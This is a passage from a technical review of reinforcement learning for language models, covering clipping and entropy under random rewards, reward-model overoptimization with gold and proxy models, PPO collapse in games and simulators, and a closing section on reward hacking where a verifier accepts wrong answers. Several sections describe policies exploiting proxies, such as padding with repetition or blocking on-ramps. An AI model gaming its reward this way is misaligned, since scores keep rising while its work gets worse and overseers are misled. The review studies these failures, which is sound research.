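| Both | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.197 |

The upper limit lowers entropy because it keeps the rare option from gaining much probability when its random reward is high, while the lower limit raises entropy by reducing how much probability that option loses when its reward is low. Real clipping isn't a hard limit, so the example doesn't show how large the effects will be in a language model.

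*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same two effects under simplifying assumptions and tests them with random rewards. In runs that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, tightening the upper clipping limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower one raised it. When both limits were 0.2, the upper one had more effect and entropy fell. Adding a small KL penalty didn't change the direction of either effect.

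Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models trained with equal upper and lower limits. In the Qwen model, it fell when the coin came up heads 30% or 70% of the time, and when the rewards came from a normal distribution. The fall therefore probably doesn't depend on one model family or one kind of random reward.

The fall in entropy comes from the combination of clipping and a policy that already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Trained language models usually give nearly all the probability to one token. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. A model with untrained, random weights gives every token nearly the same probability. When the random-reward experiment was repeated on such a model, its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data, even with clipping limits tight enough to take effect.

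The theory covers only tabular policies. To test whether the effects also occur with shared weights and the AdamW optimizer, the researchers copied the full training state of a 3B model after one update. They then made the next update with neither limit, one, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015, whether or not the other limit was active. This test used true rewards, so it also suggests that the two effects aren't specific to random rewards.

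So even when the reward favours no response, training can follow the kind of unintended signal that Dong and colleagues describe.

### A gradient explosion under random rewards

Removing clipping prevented the fall in entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it made training unstable in another model. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on random rewards without clipping. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping, and they report no gradient explosion there.

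The reward was a coin flip, so reward hacking can't explain this crash. Chen and colleagues attribute the crash to oversized updates, which they consider a greater risk in models that write long responses. The training-inference mismatch may also have contributed, since it tends to do more harm in long responses.

Two research groups found that entropy falls under random rewards with ordinary clipping, and one of them found this in three model families. There is less evidence on explosions, with only one reported example. It shows that an explosion can happen without an exploitable reward, but not how often this happens.

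### Why accuracy sometimes rises

Researchers still disagree about why a model would become more accurate when its reward contains no information. Falling entropy isn't enough to explain it. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose while entropy was rising. When they switched to harder training problems from past AIME contests and left clipping enabled, entropy fell and accuracy got worse. Entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models, where Shao and colleagues often found no gain.

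Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500 problems, so random rewards may have helped the model recall answers. On new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen, accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond the original model's abilities, but random and incorrect rewards didn't.

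*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that carry out this recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This selection assumes that these improvements come from recall, so the study can suggest how recall might work but can't measure how much of the gain comes from it.

Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the full explanation. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained from random rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have been trained on the test problems, gained less than the larger models. But their paper is inconsistent about the Llama model. One passage describes both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, while an appendix lists Llama among the families with no reported contamination. They also note that their training problems don't appear in the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but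 the concern is about the test problems.

Some of the gain may also come from starting scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that reinforcement learning papers report for untrained models with official or standardized results, and *Spurious Rewards* is among the papers they question. Chen and colleagues mention one possible reason for such a gap, which is that Shao and colleagues' prompt didn't ask for the final answer in a box. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format. If a model starts with a low score because the prompt is unfamiliar, it may improve partly by returning to the format it knows best.

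Chen and colleagues' explanation is that strong models benefit more. In training on AIME problems, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved early, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated for 20 passes through the data. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly links surprising results in reinforcement learning to how well the model already fits the task.

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues calculate how much total advantage the correct rollouts lose when coin flips replace true rewards. If 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, true rewards put each correct rollout 0.5 above the group's average, for a total advantage of 4 before dividing by the standard deviation. With coin flips, the expected total is zero, so the loss is 4. If 14 rollouts are correct, the loss is only 14 × 0.125 = 1.75. A strong model therefore loses less advantage, and its accuracy should fluctuate less.

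This calculation doesn't explain why accuracy would go up. The expected total for correct rollouts under coin flips is zero however strong the model is, so on average the rewards don't push the model towards correct answers. The loss is also symmetric, so it is again 1.75 if only 2 of the 16 rollouts are correct, although Chen and colleagues expect weak models to do worse. The experiments suggest that a model's starting ability matters, but this theory doesn't show how.

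### Why real rewards can behave differently

Random rewards show what an algorithm does without a signal, but a real signal can outweigh these effects. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, removing the upper clipping limit and keeping the lower one at 0.2 made entropy rise under random rewards, but entropy fell with the same limits under true rewards. The random-reward run used a 1.5B model and the true-reward run a 3B model, so the reward wasn't the only difference. Still, the covariance formula predicts this reversal if likely responses are also more often correct.

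The true reward can also change entropy much more than random rewards do. In the earlier example of a policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, rewarding only the likely token lowered entropy by $0.22\eta$ under natural policy gradient, or by about $0.55\eta$ after dividing the advantages by their standard deviation of 0.4. For the same policy, coin-flip rewards with groups of 16 would lower entropy by only about $0.005\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.1$, the $0.55\eta$ drop from the true reward is about a thousand times larger.

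The direction of the clipping effects seems to carry over to training with true rewards. In three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with true rewards, removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average single-attempt accuracy barely changed. Tightening the lower limit too far can make entropy grow out of control, which happened in a 3B model when the limit was 0.1 but not when it was 0.15. An engineer could use random-reward runs to learn whether a clipping limit raises or lowers entropy, but would need true rewards to find out what level entropy reaches.

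The risk of a crash under random rewards may not carry over to real rewards either. With a real reward, a group stops contributing updates once all its answers are right. With coin flips, 16 rollouts get identical rewards only once in 32,768 groups, so noise keeps changing the policy even on problems it has mastered. A random-reward run could therefore become unstable when a real-reward run would settle. The real-reward run could also be the less stable one, because a real reward can push the policy in one direction for thousands of steps, for example towards much longer responses, and random updates would rarely move it that far.

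## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Open-ended tasks such as giving advice have no answer key. The true reward is people's judgement, which costs too much to collect at every step of a run, so researchers use the score of a gold reward model instead. They can then track this simulated true reward throughout training, although most of them train on a proxy.

### A large model in place of people

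The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI. The researchers simulated the true reward with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. A policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the one the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's score, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model. They left out the KL penalty, which in their tests had much the same effect as stopping training early.

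The proxies are smaller than the gold model because a real reward model is also a simplified copy of human judgement.

### How the gold score rises and falls

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

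The starting model scores zero. The constant $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The score peaks when the derivative, $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, is zero. This happens at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$.

| KL from the starting model | $d$ | Gold score |
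|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, and by 148 the policy is no better than when it started. Whatever the curve's constants are, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Larger proxies had about the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta$. In the example, reducing $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of 106 and raises the peak score to 3.1. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL.

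The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score also rose and then fell, but followed a different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. They chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked that it predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

### What a falling gold score leaves open

Noise alone can make a proxy overstate progress, without any real exploitation. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing a response whose proxy score is 2 points above average then raises the gold score by 1 point on average. The average gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from policies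 writing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

The optimization itself could also lower the gold score, for example through biased updates or a loss of entropy. Two results give good reason to doubt that this was the main cause. PPO's proxy score kept rising, so PPO wasn't destroying the policy's ability to earn the reward it trained on. The gold score also fell under best-of-$n$ sampling, which never changes the model's weights. Compared at equal proxy scores, PPO even reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$n$.

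The remaining case is damage that the proxy doesn't penalize. A policy that has lost entropy may start repeating itself. If the proxy ignores repetition, the gold score can then fall while the proxy score rises for other reasons. A policy may also produce the same text as an exploit, because the proxy rewards length and repetition is an easy way to write more. The definition used so far counts both as reward hacking. A better reward model would remove the incentive to repeat in the second case, but it might do little about repetition caused by lost entropy.

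Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe a policy trained on a single proxy that was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one and then wrote repeatedly that it was a major hub. They conclude that the proxy had learned to favour long answers. That is plausible, but repetition is also a common symptom of entropy collapse. A policy trained on an ensemble of proxies also repeated nearly the same sentence several times when asked for an analogy for cloud computing, and the gold score didn't decline in that run.

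### Changing the reward and keeping the algorithm

If PPO itself caused the decline, a better reward shouldn't prevent it. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose four proxies give a padded answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give a good answer 2.5. Averaging the scores would favor the padded answer, 3 to 2.5, but using the lowest score would favor the good answer, 2.5 to 2.

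| Combined reward | Padded answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

Averaging still lets one faulty proxy make the padded answer win. The other two methods don't.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies in the main tests 44 million. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. The main PPO results average three seeds, and most of the other PPO comparisons use one. The two cautious rewards reduced the decline in gold score without a KL penalty and eliminated it with a small penalty of 0.01, even in a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to avoid the decline, and performed worse as a result.

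The same algorithm with the same small penalty produced a decline under one reward but not another, so PPO alone wasn't enough to cause it, at least at that penalty. The proxies' disagreement also suggests exploitation. During training on the mean of noisy proxies, the variance between them grew to about 2.5 times its initial value, compared with about 1.2 times when the reward penalized variance. This isn't proof, since proxies might disagree about any unusual text, whatever led the policy to write it.

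Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, ran a similar comparison using short, readable formulas as proxies. When the reward was the number of words, the gold score rose for 1,000 to 1,500 PPO steps and then fell. Penalizing repetition made the fall much smaller. A formula that also measured relevance, and treated factual questions differently from open-ended ones, raised the gold score fairly steadily over 5,000 steps. The choice of formula almost certainly caused the decline, since nothing else changed.

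### Retraining the proxy

A proxy learns from the responses of an early policy and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Iterated RLHF addresses this by collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, retraining the proxy and then training the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and the constants stay the same, the gold score becomes $d(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$. In the example above, a policy at a KL of 100 would score 6.33 after four rounds instead of 0.79 after one.

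In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round had 6,000 PPO steps and almost no KL penalty. They used eight seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

In the first round, the gold score (the simulated true reward) fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round stayed above zero even at high KL. Training the proxy reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. The gains became smaller after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in every setting.

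Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse, although this is the case the formula describes. These policies declined again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model improved every round with the same method of combining data. Wolf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the falling entropy of policies that had trained for so long.

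This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the two failures interact. An early exploit may leave a policy with too little variety to benefit from a better reward later. But the policies that continued had also moved much further from the original model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

### Training on the true score

A more direct test is to train one policy on the gold score and another on the proxy, using the same algorithm, and compare their gold scores at the same KL. If the gold score falls only for the policy trained on the proxy, the proxy's errors are necessary for the decline. If it falls for both, optimization can cause a decline even without a flawed reward.

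Most studies that simulate the true reward do not include a run trained directly on it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), every algorithm trains on the same proxy. *InfoRM* (2024) compares its method with a model that had no reinforcement learning, a standard proxy with and without a KL penalty, and an ensemble, but none of these baselines trains on the simulated true reward.

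The closest experiment to this question is by Razin and colleagues, who compared training on the true reward with training on learned reward models. Long training on the learned models could lower the true score. They repeated training three times with each reward. Among policies with the same true score, those trained on more accurate rewards had usually moved less from the starting model, so part of the movement under less accurate rewards was wasted or harmful. The pattern was similar with a smaller policy and with a different model supplying the true reward.

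These runs were gentle, with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a KL penalty of 0.05 and only three passes over about 8,300 prompts, so they provide little evidence about heavy optimization. Razin and colleagues mention that excessive learning rates made training unstable, but they don't specify whether this included runs on the true reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes PPO runs on an exact reward, the score of a classifier that judges whether a movie review is positive. The paper's own method, which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning, earned more reward at every KL, even though PPO had access to the true score. PPO's shortfall therefore came from optimization, not a flawed reward. The paper suggests that learning can become unstable because some prompts have higher typical scores than others, which makes the gradients noisy unless the update subtracts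 a good estimate of this difference. However, the PPO runs aimed for a KL of only 3 to 12, and the paper reports lower efficiency, not a collapse.

*Correlated Proxies* trained policies on both the true reward and a proxy in four simulated environments that don't involve language. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds for policies trained without a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

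| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short total commute. The policy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Across the environments, the large losses came from training on the proxy. Training on the true reward beat the base policy in every environment, and the results varied too little between seeds for any run to have fallen back to the base policy's level.

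The paper calls the true-reward runs an upper bound, but in the tomato environment a policy trained on the proxy, with a penalty for visiting unusual states, scored higher, at 9.17. The true-reward run had therefore not found the best available policy, which is a mild failure of optimization.

### When the gold model is wrong

*Correlated Proxies* omits a true-reward result for language models because the researchers found that a policy could hack the gold model too, given enough optimization.

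The main weakness of this design is that the gold model, which supplies the simulated true reward, is itself a neural network and will give some poor responses high scores. If it scores an answer higher when the last paragraph appears three times, a policy trained on it will learn to repeat the paragraph. This counts as success in the experiment because the gold model's score is the true reward by definition, but anyone reading the answer would see it as reward hacking.

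Kim and Seo trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on rewards from their 34-billion-parameter gold model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers, rose from 23% to 44%, but its score on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with reference answers, fell from 34.9 to 17.3. Training with the same algorithm, PPO, on the readable formula described earlier kept the score at 34.9, so PPO doesn't always cause this loss. Some of the drop may be due to length, because SuperNI measures word overlap with the reference answers and training on the gold model tends to make responses longer. In a run on other data, the average response grew from 126 to 220 tokens.

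The weakness also affects what counts as instability. Since the best policy under a graded reward can have zero entropy, a policy trained on the gold score could give one strange response every time and still be optimal. Only a fall in the gold score would show that optimization had failed by the experiment's own standard.

These experiments can also understate reward hacking, because reward models may have correlated errors, as Gao and colleagues warn. If the proxy and the gold model both overvalue long answers, the gold score won't reveal an exploit that people would find.

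### The missing experiment

No published language-model experiment appears to train separate runs on the gold and proxy scores, continue both past the KL where the proxy run declines, and report reward, KL and entropy for each. The existing runs on a true reward are too short, stay too close to the starting model or leave out some of these measurements. The experiment wouldn't need new methods, since the gold model already scores responses during evaluation.

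The experiment would need three groups of runs, one trained on the proxy, one on the gold score and one on a fresh coin flip for each response. Each group would have at least five seeds, and all would use the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and software. The coin-flip group is needed because training on the gold score counteracts any change that lowers it, which can hide damage that would otherwise accumulate. All the rewards should have the same variance at the start, or one group will take larger steps.

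Researchers would record the training reward, gold score, entropy, gradient size, response length and repetition. People would also rate a sample of responses without knowing which run produced each one. Because runs can reach a given KL at different times, researchers should compare them at equal KL as well as at equal steps, using one KL formula throughout. Coste and colleagues, for example, average half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio. If this logarithm is 10 for a whole response, their formula gives 50, while the ordinary one gives 10.

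| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The gold score falls under the proxy but not under gold training | The decline requires errors in the proxy |
| It falls under both at a similar KL | Optimization can cause the decline without exploitation |
| It falls under both, but further under the proxy | Both contribute, though the difference doesn't measure their shares exactly |
| It falls just as far under coin flips | Moving that far from the starting model does the damage, whatever the reward |
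| It keeps rising under gold training while people's ratings fall | The policy is exploiting the gold model |
| It stays high under gold training while entropy approaches zero | The policy has narrowed without losing reward, which may be the optimum |

If the gold score fell under gold training, the next step would be to repeat those runs with a sampler that matches the trainer exactly, as in the VeXact experiments. This would show whether the cause was numerical mismatch or another optimization problem.

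## Collapse in games and simulators

In games and physics simulators, a program calculates the score from what happened, so there is no gold model to exploit. Runs also take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them many times and continue them for millions of steps. In several such experiments, a policy improved for a long time and then lost most of its score.

### Why exploitation can't explain a falling score

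As in language models, a policy whose score is falling isn't exploiting that score, although an earlier exploit may have led to the fall. This is true even when the score is a poor measure of what the designers want. If the racing boat that circled for power-ups had started hitting walls and losing points, those losses wouldn't have been an exploit.

This argument works only if the score that fell is the one used in training. Atari agents often train on just the sign of each reward, so a 20-point target and a 500-point target both count as 1. A policy could then score fewer game points while getting more training reward by hitting many low-point targets. Some algorithms also add a bonus for entropy, which rewards acting at random.

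### PPO runs that learn and then fail

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, used PPO to train policies on six Atari games and four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. PPO trained two networks, the policy and a critic that predicts future reward to provide the baseline for the advantages. The researchers used five seeds per setting and varied the number of passes through each batch before collecting new data.

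The score collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. Extra passes made the collapse happen sooner but weren't necessary for it. With the standard four passes, PPO collapsed on the game Phoenix when training continued for 200 million steps, twice as long as in the main experiments. The researchers reproduced the collapse with a modified version of CleanRL, a separate PPO implementation, so a bug in their own code is an unlikely cause.

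The Atari runs trained on the sign of the reward plus a small entropy bonus, so a collapse in game score alone doesn't rule out that training succeeded on that different objective. The robot runs also collapsed, and they used neither the sign of the reward nor an entropy bonus.

In these failures, unlike in entropy collapse, the policies ended with high entropy, so an engineer watching for a fall in entropy would have missed the problem. The policies chose among actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state of the game.

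### How lost features weaken clipping

In the Atari networks, the last hidden layer turns each input into 512 numbers, called features, and the output layer uses them to calculate the probability of each action. Moalla and colleagues measured the rank of these features, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of their variation. If four directions account for 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the rank is 3. If one direction accounts for 99.5%, the rank is 1, and the network represents each input with little more than a single number.

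The rank of the policy's features declined in five of the six games. In Phoenix, the inputs to the last hidden layer kept growing, and more of its units became "dead", meaning they output zero for every state in the batch. Once all the units are dead, the action probabilities depend only on constants in the output layer. The critic's rank was still high when the Phoenix policy collapsed, so the critic probably didn't cause the failure.

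Clipping is supposed to prevent such drastic changes, but updates from other states can still push a probability past the clipping limit. These side effects are usually small when states have different features, but at rank 1 every update affects every state.

Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with two states and two actions. Suppose the network represents state $x$ as 1 and state $y$ as 3, and the first action's logit exceeds the second's by that number times a weight $w$. At $w=0$, both actions have a probability of 0.5 in both states. If the first action is better in both states and the clipping limit is 10%, the first action's probability should stop rising at 0.55. It reaches 0.55 in state $y$ when $w$ is 0.067, but updates from state $x$ keep increasing $w$ until it is 0.20. By then, the probability in state $y$ has risen to 0.65, almost three times the intended increase.

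In the experiments, violations of the clipping limit became extreme when the rank fell to single digits. At higher ranks, rank and violations were not significantly correlated. So the failure of clipping may speed up the final collapse, but it doesn't explain why the features began to deteriorate. Around the time of the collapse, the networks also became much worse at learning new targets, which helps explain why they didn't recover.

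To test the account, the researchers added Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), a penalty on changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer since the policy collected the current batch. This limits changes in the features as well as in the action probabilities. With PFO, they no longer saw collapses in 15 runs each of Phoenix and NameThisGame, another Atari game. The features had higher rank and the clipping violations were smaller. This supports the proposed chain, but PFO changes several steps in it at once, so the result doesn't show which one matters most.

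Another test changed how often the policy received a reward. Sharing layers between the policy and the critic helped in Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, but hurt when the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards. Hiding rewards at random cuts every policy's expected reward to a tenth and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the reward was no easier to game, but the network had less to learn from.

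### The role of the Adam optimizer

Dohare, Lan and Mahmood showed in a 2023 workshop paper that PPO can collapse in long runs. They linked the failure to Adam's default settings, according to Moalla and colleagues.

Adam divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. By default, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000, so the first reacts much sooner if gradients suddenly grow. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.0001, then rises to and stays at 0.01. Within 12 updates, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their normal size, even though the gradient is still small. *Adam on Local Time* likewise found that changes in gradient size during reinforcement learning can cause overly large updates.

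The proposed fix is to make both averages discount past gradients at the same rate. The average of a set of gradients can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so with this change no weight can move by more than the learning rate in one update.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the collapse with default PPO settings in several MuJoCo tasks, averaging 30 runs for each. The score fell gradually while the KL divergence from the previous policy rose. Limiting every weight to a fixed range prevented the fall and kept the KL small. The paper left out tasks in which PPO didn't collapse, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

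Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant to walk forwards. Its average reward over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. When the researchers penalized large weights slightly and kept resetting a few little-used units, the ant improved throughout 50 million steps. In a version where the floor's friction kept changing, a specially tuned Adam optimizer reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

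Moalla and colleagues also tried giving Adam's two averages the same memory. This improved the features in the Atari games but didn't prevent collapse. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), a small experiment with a simulated car, PPO with equal memory learned quickly and then collapsed quickly. Since equal memory rules out steps larger than the learning rate, such steps may contribute to collapse but aren't necessary for it.

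### A plateau that can be reversed

A policy can also stop improving without lasting damage to its network. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trained a policy to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. When they allowed it to change a lot between batches, it kept overshooting a good solution. Its success rate levelled off early, although the gradients and the KL divergence from the previous policy stayed large.

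Restricting the changes after the plateau let the same policy resume learning and catch up with runs that had been restricted from the start. Loosening the restriction in a successful run brought performance back down. Beukman and colleagues call the loss measured on each batch a poor "proxy" for the true objective, by which they mean that it is a noisy estimate, not that the policy exploits it.

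### Zero collapse in a simulated auction

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies a policy that bids for advertising space. In each episode, the policy bids in five auctions against an opponent that always bids 5, and it pays its own bid whenever it wins. The reward is profit, which is also the goal, so the policy can't game it.

In the case Kumar and colleagues examined in detail, each win was worth 10, so a winning bid earned 10 minus the bid and a losing bid earned nothing. The best bid was just above 5, and slightly lower bids lost.

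The policy draws its bids from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Lowering the mean raises profit at first. With the same standard deviation and a mean of 6, the policy loses only 2.3% of auctions. But if one large update moves the mean to 3, the policy wins about one auction in 32,000. Each update uses 250 bids, so the policy would win only about once every 126 updates. As in the bandit theory, the policy can't learn from good actions it no longer samples. When every reward in a batch is zero, REINFORCE without a baseline makes no update.

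The researchers ran three seeds at each learning rate, with 500 updates per run. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reward reached at least 5 at some point but was below 1 over the last 100 updates. The highest possible reward was 25.

| Method | Learning rate | Result in three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | $10^{-7}$ | All collapsed early |
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | $10^{-6}$ | Two collapsed early and one stayed low |
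| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | $10^{-5}$ | None reached an average reward of 1 |
| Policy with a critic | $10^{-9}$ | All improved slowly without collapsing |
| Policy with a critic | $10^{-8}$ | All improved substantially, then collapsed |
| Policy with a critic | $10^{-7}$ | All collapsed early |

These learning rates look tiny partly because the software added up the loss over all 250 bids instead of averaging it.

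Limiting the total change in the weights at each update kept the reward high in all 18 REINFORCE runs, which suggests that oversized steps caused those collapses. The network's ReLU output function may also have contributed, because it has no gradient when its input is negative, so a bid could get stuck at zero. A smoother function prevented collapse at some learning rates but not at higher ones.

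Some runs with a critic still collapsed when the researchers used both remedies. To find out why, they examined one run without these remedies shortly before it collapsed, at a point where the policy had won one auction and had two left. The simulator gives the reward for wins only at the end, so the policy would still have had an expected future reward of about 10 if it lost the next auction. Winning with a bid just above 5 would have raised the total to about 15. But the critic predicted almost no future reward either way, so winning looked like a loss of 5. The policy therefore received a signal to bid too low, even though the reward was exact. This resembles objective-level hacking, because the unintended signal came from the training method.

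The experiment used very small networks and a single kind of auction. An earlier paper, *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), also found that standard PPO is unstable when rewards vanish outside a limited range of actions.

### What carries over to language models

Reusing old data is a risk in both settings. Extra passes over the same data sped up the collapse in Moalla and colleagues' experiments, and He and colleagues found that more updates per batch made a language model's entropy fall faster. But the amount of reuse differs. Moalla and colleagues' standard settings use 16 updates per batch in Atari and 320 in the robot tasks, while the language-model runs described earlier mostly have one to eight.

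Clipping can fail in language models for the same basic reason, because all tokens share the same weights. It is less clear whether language models' features lose rank, because Moalla and colleagues tested only small networks without normalization layers, and no Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Larger networks may not be protected, since *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that gradients weaken across a network's layers when the policy and its data keep changing.

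The loss of signal in the auction closely resembles what happens in GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. A length limit could create a similar sudden drop in reward, because longer reasoning may improve accuracy until the response runs past the limit and earns nothing. This could partly explain why the Clip-Cov run crashed after its responses reached the limit, but nobody has tested this explanation.

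Language models also start with features learned from large amounts of text, while the game networks start with random weights and learn their features during reinforcement learning. Most of the language-model runs made only a few thousand weight updates, compared with about a million in the 200-million-step Phoenix runs. A slow loss of features might not show up in so short a run, whereas numerical mismatch can crash a language model within a few hundred steps.

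The critic's error in the auction can't occur in GRPO, which gives each response a single reward and has no critic. It can still occur in language models trained with PPO and a learned critic.

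## Reward hacking during stable training

The collapses described so far show that training can become unstable when the policy isn't exploiting its reward. In theory, a policy can also exploit its reward in a run that never becomes unstable, even with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Several language models have raised their measured reward steadily by cheating, though there is less evidence on how stable those runs were in other respects.

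### A reward that never falls

Moya and colleagues study a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy writes a correct response and $p_H$ the probability that it writes a hack. The verifier accepts a response with probability $p=p_G+p_H$, which is also the average reward. The hacked share, $q=p_H/p$, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong.

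If the weights move continuously along the exact gradient $g$ of the reward, the reward rises at the rate $\|g\|^2$. This rate is never negative, so the reward can't crash. The assumption excludes sampling noise, oversized steps and numerical mismatch.

Correctness can still fall. Since $p_G=p(1-q)$, its rate of change is

$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The first term is the gain in correctness from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss from a growing hacked share. Moya and colleagues proved that the reward rises while correctness falls over some part of the run exactly when $p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$ at some moment.

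In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, each with its own logit. The first is correct, the second is a hack, and the verifier rejects the third. Their starting probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Accepted (the reward) | Correct | Hack | Gain term | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 28% | 62% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 99% | 17% | 82% | 0.00003 | 0.0009 |

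Correctness peaks at about 28%, when the verifier accepts roughly 85% of responses, and then declines while the reward keeps rising. The size of the gradient falls from 0.31 to 0.01, so the run would look increasingly stable to an engineer.

Correctness declines here because of the crowding effect described earlier, with the hack now the more common of the two rewarded responses. Exact natural policy gradient would keep the ratio of hacks to correct responses at 3:2, and correctness would rise to nearly 40%. So the decline in this example depends on the update rule as well as the verifier's mistake.

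### What makes hacks spread

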